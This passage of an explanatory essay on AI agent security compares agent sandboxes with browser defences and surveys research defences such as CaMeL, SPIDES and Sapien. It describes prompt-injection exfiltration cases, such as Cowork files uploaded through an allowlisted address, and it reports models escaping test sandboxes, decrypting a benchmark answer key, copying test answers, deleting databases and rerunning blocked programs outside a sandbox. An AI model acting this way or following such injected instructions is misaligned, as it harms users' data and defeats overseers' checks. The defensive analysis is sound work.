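Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of users. Accomplish AI estimated that its attack had exposed about 500,000 people who ran Cowork locally on Macs, but the estimate doesn't show how many hours they used it or how often the agent read anything from a stranger. A rate for Claude Code's sandbox should count only the people who turned it on, because it is off by default. Everyone else is less safe without the sandbox, but its failures can't affect them.

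The largest gap in the evidence is real attacks, because agents have no equivalent of Google's yearly review of zero-days. *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, is an AI-written summary of Accomplish AI's demonstration. The malicious file in the downloads folder may have been a real attack, but the only account comes from Forever, which sells the product that stopped it.

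Some sandbox escapes have gone beyond the laboratory's control, but none in consumer products. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a zero-day to break out of an isolated test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic searched its own security tests for similar events and found unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. These cases show that a capable model can defeat a sandbox without an outside attacker. They can't be used to estimate how often sandboxes fail on home computers, because the laboratories were deliberately testing the models' hacking skills.

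Attacks on agents may also leave less evidence than attacks on browsers. A failed memory-corruption exploit often crashes the program, and the crash can lead an investigator to the flaw. Anthropic's engineers point out that when an agent follows instructions in a malicious document and sends data away, the log shows only a successful request that the agent was allowed to make. An absence of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that few have happened.

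### What a comparable record would need

A fair comparison would have to start the attacker in the same position each time. A browser attacker is assumed to already run code in the renderer, so the equivalent for agents would be code already running inside the sandbox, in a folder the user has agreed to trust. Accomplish AI's attack and most of Pillar's findings would then count as failures, but Armadin's would not, because it needs code on the host. A maker also couldn't dismiss a flaw by pointing out that the user had clicked "trust".

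Unlike a browser record, each entry would need to name the model as well as the product's version and settings. Cursor's flaw depended on what the agent did after the sandbox blocked it, so a new model could make the product safer or more dangerous without any change to the sandbox. The record would also have to include flaws that makers found and fixed themselves. GitHub's was one of these, and it would have escaped notice if Forever hadn't also found it.

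To measure how often sandboxes fail, makers would have to publish how many hours people use each agent with its sandbox on. Someone independent would have to investigate suspected attacks, as Google's researchers do for zero-days. A better search raises the count, as it did for Firefox, so the record would also need some measure of how hard people had looked. Anthropic's engineers have called for shared benchmarks and norms for disclosing flaws in agents, which would be a first step.

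## Why does an agent's intended use of tools break the comparison?

Even a complete record of sandbox escapes would leave out the harm an agent can do while its sandbox works perfectly. For example, an agent could email a tax return to a thief without escaping its sandbox, through normal use of the email tool its user gave it.

### Permitted actions and harmful ones

A sandbox limits a program to a permitted set of actions. It prevents harmful actions outside this set but has no effect on harmful actions inside it.

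Chrome's designers could limit the renderer to nearly harmless actions because displaying a web page takes very little authority. A hostile page can still show false information, but serious actions, such as sending an email, deleting an album or paying for a sofa, normally start with the user clicking a button, so the sandbox can work without any check on whether they are wise.

An agent clicks on the user's behalf, and to be useful it must be allowed to take actions such as sending, deleting and buying. The harm in those actions depends on who wanted them and why. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a tool for sending money. Its user might ask it to refund someone who paid them last week, or just to summarise an inbox. A fixed rule forbidding the tool would make the refund impossible, but one allowing it would leave the user open to theft during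 the summary.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes security as "a relational property between an action and a context". The paper's definition of context includes the user's request, the steps taken so far, the agent's memory and the current state of the files and services it works with. It also includes which sources the system has authenticated and who has permission to access what. A sandbox enforces something like the permissions, but it has almost no information about the rest.

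### One email, sent twice

Suppose a user is applying for a mortgage and asks the agent to send last year's tax return to a broker. The agent calls the email tool with the broker's address, a short message and the tax return as an attachment.

Now suppose the user hasn't applied for a mortgage, and the broker is dishonest and has sent out a brochure with a hidden line asking for the reader's tax return. The user asks the agent to tidy the downloads folder, which contains the brochure, and then email a summary to a relative. The agent reads the brochure, follows the hidden instruction, and calls the email tool with the same address, message and attachment as before.

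The two calls can be identical. In both cases, the agent reads a file it has permission to read and connects to the user's own email provider. A rule that lets the agent email only the user's contacts wouldn't help if the broker is one of them. Scanning the attachment wouldn't help either, because it is an ordinary tax return.

To tell the calls apart, Siu and colleagues would check four things at every step:

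- The user has authorised the agent's overall objective.
- The action serves that objective.
- The instruction came from an authenticated source.
- The information is going somewhere it has permission to go.

The mortgage email passes, but the brochure email fails because a stranger wrote the instruction and sending a tax return doesn't help tidy a folder. But checking the instruction's source requires knowing which text led the model to make the tool call. Siu and colleagues treat this as an "oracle", something a perfect defence would need even if nobody can build it. In practice, software would have to infer the answer from the workings of a neural network.

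### A new permitted set for each task

A fixed set of permissions has to be broad because it must cover every task. In the brochure example, the user asked for one email to a relative, so a rule written for that task alone could block all other recipients.

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, tested this idea on 20 tasks involving files and email. The agent completed none of them under a fixed policy that blocked every change, an average of 12.2 under a looser policy that blocked only deletion, and 14 with no policy. But the looser policy didn't stop inappropriate actions. The researchers had planted an email asking for messages about urgent security flaws to be forwarded, and an agent with no policy forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox.

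A language model then wrote a new policy for each task, using the user's request and other trusted information. The agent completed 12 tasks, and the policies blocked the forwarding in every task but one. In that task, the user had asked the agent to do whatever the urgent emails requested, so forwarding was part of the task. The policy would presumably also have allowed forwarding requested by an attacker's email.

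The test was small and used a model that is now old, Gemini 1.5 Pro. But a better model would still have scored zero under the strict policy, because every task required a change.

Tiffany and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether a task's rules still left any way to achieve the attacker's goal. The simplest rules were lists of the tools each task needed. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of mostly short tasks, these lists stopped 83–87% of 949 attacks, depending on the model that wrote them. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and more than 600 tools, they stopped only 32% of 212 attacks.

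The lower figure partly reflects how the researchers designed the test. Toolathlon has no attacks of its own, so they wrote some that used the tools each task needed. The 32% is therefore a poor estimate of how the lists would perform against real attackers, but the attacks directly test the permitted-set argument. In one task, the agent had to compile interview feedback into a summary, and the attacker wanted it to turn a rejection into a "strong hire". No list of tools that lets the agent write the summary can stop it from writing a false one.

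Sapien, the researchers' own system, can write tighter rules. For the refund, it can require the agent to look up last week's payments first, then let it send money only to one of those payers and only in an amount that appears in those records. Sapien stopped 65% of the Toolathlon attacks, and the agent completed almost as many tasks as it did without rules. About 84% of the attacks that still succeeded depended on the meaning of something the agent read or wrote, which can't be evaluated with a fixed check.

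Rules written for each task also depend on a clear request. Tiffany and colleagues point out that "handle my inbox" permits many actions, and people at home often give instructions like that.

### Two losses with no boundary broken

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude sent an employee's credentials to an outside address. It didn't have to escape from anything, because it could already read the credentials and reach that address. Anthropic's engineers think a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

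They concluded that only limits on the agent's environment could have prevented the theft, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the outside address. This is a good argument for sandboxes. The employee's routine task probably didn't require those credentials, so the agent was permitted to do more than it needed to.

After the exercise, staff shared the prompt in the company's internal chat to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read the chat. Staff were treating the prompt as evidence, but an agent might have treated it as an instruction. The engineers added a marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

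The second loss happened even though the sandbox limited which addresses the agent could contact. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how the security firm PromptArmor got files out of Cowork through an approved address. The address belonged to Anthropic, and Cowork couldn't work without it. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. Cowork's proxy allowed the upload because the address was on its approved list.

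The proxy approved an address, but one address can offer many functions. Anthropic's address accepts questions for the model and file uploads from anyone with a valid key. A proxy that checks only the host name can't allow the questions while blocking the uploads, or tell one customer's account from another's. Anthropic's engineers now describe an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function behind the address. A home user who approves a file-sharing site so that an agent can download from it may also be approving uploads to any account there.

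Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy passes requests to the company's address only if they carry the session's own token, so it blocks requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic's servers couldn't have made this check because they can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other programs.

The fix resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused compiler at Tymshare, which was to make each action specify whose authority it used. But Anthropic runs both the agent and the service, so it knows exactly what a proper request looks like. It doesn't know this for every other site a user might approve.

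### How browsers dealt with forged requests

One objection to the permitted-set argument is that it compares the agent with the wrong part of the browser. The browser as a whole holds the user's logins and acts in the user's name. Attackers were tricking it into misusing that authority long before AI agents existed, most famously through cross-site request forgery.

When a user logs in to a bank, the bank gives the browser a cookie that identifies the session. Traditionally, the browser attached this cookie to every request it sent to the bank, even those triggered by another site's page. A hostile page could therefore make the browser send the bank a transfer request with the user's cookie attached. The attacker couldn't see the cookie or read the bank's reply, but the attack required neither. It also required no failure of the sandbox, because the browser was a confused deputy, a program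 tricked into misusing its own authority.

Two of the researchers who described Chrome's sandbox in 2008 also studied request forgery that year. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) describes a variant that closely resembles the Cowork case. A hostile page logs the victim's browser in to an honest site under the attacker's account. If the site is a search engine that saves searches, the victim's searches then appear in the attacker's history. On PayPal, a victim could add a credit card to a dishonest merchant's account, thinking the account was their own. As with Cowork, the data goes to a trusted address but ends up in the wrong account.

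Web sites can prevent forged requests by putting a secret random value in each form and rejecting requests that lack it. This works because a hostile page can't read the value. But developers have to protect every form, and they have often forgotten the login form.

Browsers can also report where a request came from. In 2008 they already sent the address of the referring page, but many networks removed it because of privacy concerns. Barth, Jackson and Mitchell proposed sending just the page's origin, which reveals less about what the user was reading. Browsers now do this, and since 2023 all the major ones have also sent a header showing whether a request came from the same site or a different one. A site can use this information to refuse changes requested from elsewhere.

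*Cross-Site Request Forgery*, a guide written as background for a new defence in the Go programming language, recommends this approach because it requires almost no work from developers. Lock's *Understanding the Fetch Metadata HTTP headers* describes plans to use the same headers in version 11 of .NET, Microsoft's programming platform.

Request forgery had already become much rarer by then. OWASP (2017), a nonprofit, dropped it from its list of the top ten web security risks because fewer than 5% of applications still had the flaw. It estimated, without data for that year, that about 100% had it in 2007. It attributed much of the decline to modern frameworks, the ready-made code developers use to build sites, which provide protection automatically.

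Request forgery is still a problem. It ranks third in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) lists 1,750 published flaws of this kind, up from 1,301 in the previous year's list. Organisations published more flaws of all kinds in 2025 and recorded the cause more often, which may explain part of the increase. These figures are consistent with OWASP's, because even a small share of a huge number of applications can contain many flaws. None of the 1,750 was in the catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

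Browser makers also tried the more drastic step of withholding cookies by default from most requests that came from other sites. This mostly failed because it broke too many sites, especially those that let people log in with an account from another service.

### Would the same remedy work for agents?

Request forgery is a better comparison for an agent than the renderer is, because it also involves a trusted program misusing its user's authority. The remedy is attractive too, since a bank only has to check where a transfer request came from, not whether the transfer is harmful.

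The browser can report the source because it tracks which page triggered each request, and the page can't change the header. An agent's software has no equivalent record for tool calls. It could note whether the model had read anything from a stranger, as designs that restrict data flow do, but that doesn't show whether the stranger's text caused the call. The honest mortgage email might get the same label as an email the stranger's text did cause, if the agent found the broker's address in a message.

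Agents also have a wider range of legitimate reasons than websites do to act on outside requests. A bank's website can refuse nearly all requests from other sites, including transfers, with a few exceptions for logging in. But people want agents to pay invoices, accept invitations and deal with requests from their managers. An agent that ignored requests from everyone but its user couldn't do much of this work.

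A browser extension is a program that a user adds to the browser, for example to block adverts or fill in passwords. Like an agent, it often works inside pages where the user is logged in, and the user wants it to. The browser makes each extension declare which sites and functions it needs, but many useful extensions, such as ad blockers, need access to every site. Even a narrow permission does more to limit where an extension can act than what it does there.

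*Cross-Site Request Forgery* describes a case where this causes harm without malice. Some privacy extensions remove the origin from requests so that sites can't see where a visitor came from, but sites also use the origin to detect forged requests. The extension does what the user installed it to do, but it also makes the user's accounts easier to attack. The guide considers this a security flaw in the extension.

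Extensions also update themselves, so the code a user approved may not be the code that runs a month later. Anthropic warns of the same problem with connectors, which link an agent to tools on other companies' servers. The owner can change a tool's behaviour at any time after approval. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory and recommends testing any others on fake data first.

An agent's position is therefore closer to a browser extension's than to a renderer's, but extension permissions do little to solve the problem. Defenses against request forgery would help more, if someone can find a way for an agent's software to determine whose instructions the model is following.

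### Harm without an attacker

Even a perfect check on where an instruction came from would miss some harm, because a model may choose a bad way to do what its user asked. Tiffany and colleagues cite a web-browsing agent that couldn't find what it was looking for, so it collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. Other agents have emptied users' inboxes and deleted companies' databases.

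Anthropic has seen Claude search a project's change history for the answers to a coding test. On another occasion, Claude worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. People who set such tests assume that the model won't look up the answers, but a sandbox can't enforce that assumption unless someone turns it into a rule, so a model with permission to read the project's history can read any answers it contains.

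Persistence also helps make agents useful. When Sapien blocks a tool call, it returns the reason and lets the agent try again. On Toolathlon, agents got past 84% of these blocks within one retry, usually because the rule still allowed another way to do the task. Cursor's agent showed the same persistence when it reran a blocked program outside its sandbox, but the result was dangerous.

A second model can review an agent's actions and consider their purpose, which a sandbox can't do. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. According to Anthropic, it catches about 83% of "overeager" actions before they happen, which lets about one in six through, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

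### Models as insiders

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed a different comparison in October 2026. As Constantin (2026) reported in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, he wants companies to treat advanced models as insider risks, the term security teams use for people who might do harm with their legitimate access. His reason is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker, not that models are malicious.

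Companies already manage this risk with employees by confirming their identities, limiting their privileges and recording what they do. Nadella wants similar controls for models, located outside the model. He also wants an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person stop a model mid-task, and he doesn't want any model to be responsible for checking its own work.

Comparing agents to employees works well because employers also give people powers they expect them to use. A clerk who pays invoices could pay a false one, and locking the office door wouldn't prevent it. Companies use spending limits, second signatures and audits instead. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, points out that even a brilliant analyst doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account. Whether someone can do a job and whether they have the authority to do it are separate questions, but he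 thinks most companies that adopt AI settle both with a single click.

But many of these controls need an organisation. At home, the person who sets the limits is also the person who would give the second signature and read the log. An emergency brake helps only if that person is watching in time to use it, and an agent can email a tax return in about a second. Employees are also restrained by the risk of losing their jobs, which has no obvious equivalent for a model.

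The controls most likely to work at home limit harm regardless of the agent's purpose. A user could give an agent a payment card with a low limit, or use Cowork's mode that blocks file deletion. An attacker could still waste the money on the card, but couldn't empty the bank account.

### What a sandbox still guarantees

If the user had kept the tax return in a folder the agent couldn't read, the dishonest broker would have got nothing, even if his hidden line had completely fooled the model. The sandbox's limits hold as long as the sandbox itself has no flaw. A reviewing model provides no such guarantee, because a more persuasive attack might get past it.

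The guarantee covers the worst case, so a user can plan around it. They can list everything the agent can read, change or contact, imagine all of it going wrong, and decide whether they could accept the result. They probably could for a downloads folder with a backup and no private documents, but probably not for their main email account. They have to repeat this whenever they add a connector, because it gives the agent access to something beyond the folder.

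The worst case is easier to work out when tools are narrow. A tool that sends a stated amount to a stated person has an obvious effect, so software can check each call. Tiffany and colleagues note that a tool that can run any program is much harder to check, because someone would have to work out what each program does. In their Toolathlon test, they blocked the tool for running Python programs altogether.

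Finer checks on tool calls also need a boundary around them. Sapien's protection depends on the agent being unable to bypass its checks. An agent that can run its own programs with unrestricted network access may be able to send data out without ever calling the email tool. A sandbox can block that route, so that the agent can send data only through tool calls that other software can inspect.

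## Can the rule that keeps web sites apart be extended to agents?

Software that inspects an agent's tool calls needs a rule to decide which ones to allow. Browsers have long had such a rule, the same-origin policy, which normally stops a script on one site from reading another site's data, without anyone having to judge what the script is for. Since late 2025, browser makers and researchers have been trying to build an equivalent for agents, starting with those that work inside a browser.

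### How an agent connects two sites

The same-origin policy applies to scripts, not to people. A user can copy a paragraph from an email and paste it into a comment on a recipe site, and browsers allow this because a person has decided to do it. An agent can do the same with the user's logged-in accounts, but text on the recipe site may have prompted it to.

For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browser agents early that year. Four of them (ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet) could read a frame from one site embedded in a page from another, which the page's own scripts can't do. In Atlas, a test page got the agent to reveal the contents of another site's frame. The researchers tried only simple prompt injections on the other three, and none worked. They argue that in browsers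 like these, the separation between sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

An agent's memory can also mix information from different sites. Near the end of their tests, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals a fictional Alice liked, and it listed seven, gathered from earlier chats and pages. If one of those pages had belonged to a fake bank, Comet might later have given the user its phone number when asked how to call the real bank.

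Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often agents carry private data between sites. Their agents handled private information on one site, then met an injected instruction on another. With the model GPT-5.4 and simple attacks, the open-source browser BrowserOS leaked the exact information from an HR portal to Reddit in 3% of runs, but from most kinds of site to Google Forms in every run. Even without an attacker, when a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked for a summary in a text box on the page, BrowserOS copied the other site's data every time.

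Agents weaken two other protections, according to *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026). Sites strip malicious code from comments before displaying them, but an instruction to an agent in ordinary English contains no code to strip. Browsers also treat a click as a sign of what the user wants, but that assumption fails when an agent does the clicking.

### Chrome's lists of permitted sites

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's attempt to extend site separation to its own agent. For each task, the design keeps two lists of origins, together called Agent Origin Sets. The agent may read content from origins on the read-only list, and may read, click and type on origins on the read-writable list.

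Suppose a user asks the agent to find a curry recipe on one site and put the ingredients in a basket at an online grocer. A planning model reads pages and proposes each step. When it proposes a new origin, a separate gating function decides whether that origin is relevant to the task. The gating function receives no page content, so text on a page can't influence it directly. In this case it would put the recipe site on the read-only list and the grocer on the read-writable one. Chrome would then withhold everything else from the model, including adverts that other companies placed in frames on the recipe page.

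Suppose someone posts a comment under the recipe telling the agent to fetch the user's latest emails. The planning model has read the comment and may follow it. If it proposes opening the webmail site, the gating function compares that site with the user's request about curry and should refuse, which would keep the emails from reaching the model.

The attacker might also try to send data out in a web address. An address can contain text, so opening one can pass information to whoever runs the site. Chrome therefore checks addresses that the model writes and allows only known, public ones. This check follows a fixed rule rather than a model's judgement.

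A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action before Chrome carries it out. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, and checks only whether the action serves the user's goal. For example, it would approve adding coconut milk to the basket but reject changing the grocer's delivery address. If the Critic rejects an action, the planning model receives the reason, and after repeated failures the agent can return control to the user. Chrome also asks the user to confirm some actions, such as purchases.

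The lists still allow data to leak from one permitted site to another. Suppose the user also wants the agent to thank the recipe's author in a comment. The recipe site now has to be writable, and the grocer's pages show the user's home address. An injected instruction could get the agent to include that address in the comment. The Critic might object if its description of the action included the comment's text, but Parker says only that it receives "metadata". Without the comment, the recipe site could have stayed read-only, and the agent could not have sent the address there.

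The first version of Chrome's system tracked only one of the two lists, the read-writable one. With a single list, a site that the agent only needs to read must either go on the list, where the agent can also type, or stay off it and outside the system's control. The early-2026 tests, in which Chrome's agent read frames from other sites, suggest that Chrome wasn't yet filtering what the model could read. Berschadski (August 2026) described the Critic and the limit on origins in *Future Mode Part 2* as protections for Chrome's "auto browse" feature, but didn't distinguish readable origins from writable ones or announce the fuller version.

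Even the full design would be less certain than the same-origin policy, because deciding whether a site is relevant to a curry takes more judgment than checking whether two origins match. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome decides relevance or how well the decision stands up to malicious input. Keeping page content away from the gating function helps, but the planning model still chooses what to propose after reading the page, and an online spice shop would look relevant even if an attacker ran it.

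### When a site is too large a unit, or too small

Wang and colleagues tried a stricter version of the rule in a system called SOPGuard, which labels everything the agent reads with its origin. If the agent tries to write labelled data into a different origin, SOPGuard stops and prompts the user. On the researchers' own benchmark, it eliminated leaks between sites with no detectable loss of usefulness, and tasks took only 2–6% longer.

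SOPGuard's labels are less dependable than a browser's. If an agent reads five sites and then writes a summary, SOPGuard uses the agent's own model to identify which of the five the summary came from. GPT-5.4's answers closely matched those of human annotators, but a browser determines where a page came from without relying on a model that has read the page.

A deeper problem is that the boundary between sites may be in the wrong place. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *SPIDES* with two tasks. In the first, a user wants to know whether a discount on a speaker is genuine, so the agent has to copy the product's name from a deals site into a shopping search engine. This is harmless, but it moves data from one origin to another, and SOPGuard interrupted the user in all 25 runs.

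In the second task, a private message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. The message, the address and the profile all belong to the same origin. SOPGuard allowed the copying, and the address became public in all 25 runs.

In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) divide a site by what the agent can do there. They call Chrome's lists coarse, because an agent that can type on a site can do anything there that the user can. Their system doesn't regulate clicks, since a click on the same spot can open an email on one page and delete it on another. When the researchers barred an agent from going directly to a site, it searched for the site and clicked the result.

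ceLLMate checks the requests that the browser sends to each site, because any change to the user's account there has to arrive as a request. The site publishes an "agent sitemap" explaining what its requests do, such as viewing a basket, changing it or placing an order. A model reads the user's task and selects the fewest ready-made policies that cover it, and the user confirms the selection. For the curry, the policies could let the agent fill the basket but not check out. If the user also wanted to place the order, a policy could set a limit of $50 and allow only one order. Without the second condition, the agent could place two orders of $49.

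Three models chose the right policies for at least 94% of tasks in each category tested. To test enforcement, the researchers ran scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, a site for storing code. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks and slowed page loading by 7–15%. But every attack needed an action that the policy prohibited, so the test shows that ceLLMate enforces its policies but doesn't measure how many real attacks those policies would stop. For example, a policy that lets the agent comment on a recipe also lets it put the user's address in the comment. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this, and their system doesn't track whether a stranger's text influenced a request. It also needs sites to write the sitemaps and gives no extra protection on sites that haven't.

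### Following the data

CaMeL tracks how untrusted content influences an agent's actions. Debenedetti and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), and it partly inspired Chrome's Critic. It builds on Willison's 2023 idea of dividing the agent's work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out before any untrusted content arrives. A quarantined model reads that content, but it can't call tools and can only fill in values that the program needs.

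For the curry, the program might open the recipe, have the quarantined model extract the ingredients, search the grocer for each one and add it to the basket. A malicious comment could add forty bags of flour to the ingredients, but it couldn't add a step that opens the user's email, because the program was already complete. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this "control-flow integrity", a term from conventional security for making a program follow only the paths a policy permits.

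CaMeL also labels each value with where it came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels on its inputs. A policy could let the user's address go to the grocer but not into a comment. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that such a policy applies to one tool call at a time, so it can't easily express a rule about the whole task, such as that some step must eventually happen.

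*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of mostly short tasks. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 67% of ordinary tasks using GPT-5.2 and 71% using MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, it completed 37.5% with either model, because they were so strict that they made many tasks impossible.

The security results make this trade-off look poor. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked all 588 attacks in the runs that finished, and with them off it still blocked all but 5 of 622, so on this benchmark nearly all the protection came from writing the program first. However, the attacks are older than CaMeL and were not designed to exploit the values that the quarantined model fills in. The policies would probably matter more against attacks that were.

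Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program changes a public note only if the user's bank balance is low. Anyone who sees an unchanged note can then infer that the balance is high. CaMeL misses this leak because it updates a label only when the program changes the value. Their own system closes this kind of gap with a computer-checked proof. Randori, an agent they built on it, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies turned off, and attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

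Randori's usefulness depends partly on an exception called endorsement, which lets the agent's plan specify in advance a particular piece of outside data to trust, such as the amount on a bill. Both successful attacks exploited this exception. The user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL had already excluded this case from the attacks it was meant to prevent. Labels cannot resolve it, because the user did tell the agent to follow the file.

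A plan written in advance is also less suited to tasks where something unexpected can happen, such as an online grocer running out of coconut milk or showing a pop-up. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that work from pictures of the screen, using 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Fake cookie banners remained a problem because the checks could not reliably distinguish them from real ones without also disrupting ordinary tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested other defences on tasks that change along the way. All the defences built on GPT-4o made the agent much less useful on these tasks than it was without protection, although most had done well on AgentDojo.

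SPIDES applies CaMeL's approach to the browser without fixing the whole plan beforehand. Sites that the user trusts mark each part of a page to show whether the site vouches for it and who may see it. A shop would vouch for its prices but not its customer reviews, and would mark a saved card number as private. At first, the agent receives only placeholders for the reviews and the card number. It can have a quarantined model process a review without seeing the text. If the agent asks to see the review, SPIDES treats everything it does afterwards as possibly influenced by a stranger. The agent then needs the user's approval to click or submit anything on a site where the user may have an account.

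SPIDES protected the recovery email address by requiring approval to save any change to the profile once the agent had read the stranger's message. Copying the speaker's name from one site to another did not in itself require approval, and in 21 of the 25 runs the user wasn't interrupted at all.

Zverev and colleagues compared the systems on 28 simulated web sites with 56 tasks and 56 attacks. In most of the attacks, they assumed that any model that read the attacker's text would follow it exactly. SPIDES blocked every attack, while 53–73% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. SOPGuard did much worse than on its own benchmark because that benchmark tested only leaks between sites, while this one also included attacks within a site and attacks that made the agent do something harmful. SPIDES completed 67–86% of ordinary tasks and did better than SOPGuard on them with two of the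 five models.

SPIDES interrupts the user more often, requiring an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, and the test assumed a user who always recognised a dangerous request. SPIDES also needs web sites to label their pages correctly. The researchers compare these labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for blind users, but if a shop forgot to mark its reviews as untrusted, any reviewer could plant instructions for the agent.

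### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta proposed a much simpler rule in *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025. It took the name and the form from Chromium's Rule of 2, and also credited Willison's lethal trifecta. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
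- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The last property in Meta's version is broader than its counterpart in Willison's trifecta, which covered only sending data out. It also covers an agent that deletes files without sending anything. An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

A developer can apply this rule without labelling data or rewriting web sites. But many useful tasks need all three properties. The shopping agent reads pages that strangers have written on, uses an account containing the user's address, and changes the basket. The agent in the downloads folder reads strangers' files alongside the user's own and sends an email.

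Chromium's rule is easier to satisfy because its engineers can usually remove a property without changing what a component does. An image decoder rewritten in Rust still decodes the same images, but removing a property from an agent usually removes part of its job. Dividing the task into separate sessions can help. One session could read the recipe and list the ingredients, and after the user had checked the list, a fresh session could do the shopping. But the grocer's site has customer reviews, so the second session would also encounter strangers' text.

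Willison welcomed the rule but objected that an agent with only two of the properties can still be dangerous. One that reads untrustworthy input and can change things may do damage even without access to private data.

SPIDES can be seen as a more flexible form of Meta's rule. Its agent can start with access to private data and the ability to act, and it loses the ability to act freely only if it chooses to read a stranger's text. Many tasks don't require reading such text, so the agent can finish them without supervision. Meta's rule would require supervision throughout, because the agent might encounter such text at any point.

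### What would count as an origin on a desktop?

All the browser designs rely on a page's origin, which the browser gets from the page's address. The user doesn't have to assign the origin, the page normally can't change it, and it usually corresponds to the organisation that runs the site. A desktop computer lacks equivalent information. It records an owner for each file, but that owner is the user for nearly all the files an agent would handle.

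Meng and colleagues mention other systems that attach permissions to files (Linux), system services (Android), and the functions of a web service (OAuth, the standard that lets one service use part of a person's account on another). In each, someone who understands the program chooses its permissions in advance. An agent has no such person and gets only a sentence from the user describing a task.

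The obvious way to extend the rule to agents is to separate folders, since Cowork and Codex already use them as boundaries and the operating system can enforce them. Separating folders limits how much an agent can damage, but a folder doesn't show where a file came from or who wrote it. The downloads folder may hold both a bank statement and a stranger's CV, and the rule would let an agent mix the two freely. If the agent moved the CV into a folder of work documents, the rule would treat it like the employer's contracts.

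An account could mean the user's account on the computer or their accounts with online services. Giving the agent its own Windows account, as Microsoft's agent workspace does, separates the agent from the user but doesn't keep the CV apart from the contracts. Online accounts are more like origins. An employer's storage service and a personal email account each check who is logging in and keep their own data, so a rule could stop an agent from carrying files from one to the other. Within an email account, though, messages from the bank sit beside messages from anyone who knows the address, which is the same problem as with the private message on the social network. Saving an attachment also tends to remove its link to the account. The Mark of the Web may preserve some record of where the file came from, but it is easily lost.

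The third candidate is the task. The limits in Chrome's lists, ceLLMate's policies and CaMeL's program all come from the user's request, and a desktop agent's limits could too. If the user asked it to tidy the downloads folder and email a summary to a relative, the agent could make changes only in that folder and send only one message, to that relative's address.

Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, show how to enforce such narrow limits. When their agent opens an invoice, it receives a short summary and a reference number, which works much like Hardy's capability, while the invoice stays in protected storage. To send the invoice, the agent proposes a complete request, including the recipient. A separate program sends the invoice only if the request exactly matches the one that a policy has approved for that session, so the agent can't change the recipient after approval. On AgentDojo,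 using the older model GPT-4o mini, this system reduced successful attacks from 31% to under 1%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70% to 61%.

SecureClaw assumes that every action with an outside effect passes through its checks, so, like Sapien, it would need a sandbox around an agent that can run its own programs.

Even a perfectly enforced task has weaknesses as a substitute for an origin. As with Sapien's rules, its limits are only as clear as the request. ceLLMate grants no access if the user doesn't name a site, but home users would soon abandon an agent that refused every request as vague as "sort out my files". Everything in a task also shares the same limits. The tax return and the dishonest broker's brochure were both in the folder that the user wanted tidied, so a boundary around the task wouldn't separate them. Information can also outlast the task. If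 the agent saves notes from the brochure and reads them a week later, the broker's instructions could appear to be the agent's own work.

A desktop agent would therefore need limits on its actions based on its task, and a separate label on each piece of data recording where it came from. Existing sandboxes and tool checks could enforce many of those limits. Labelling is harder, because the label would have to survive whenever a program copied, unpacked, converted or summarised a file. Browsers and email programs could reliably attach a label when they save a file, since they know its source then. After that, keeping the label would depend on the operating system and every other program that handled the file.

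## Do permission prompts protect users?

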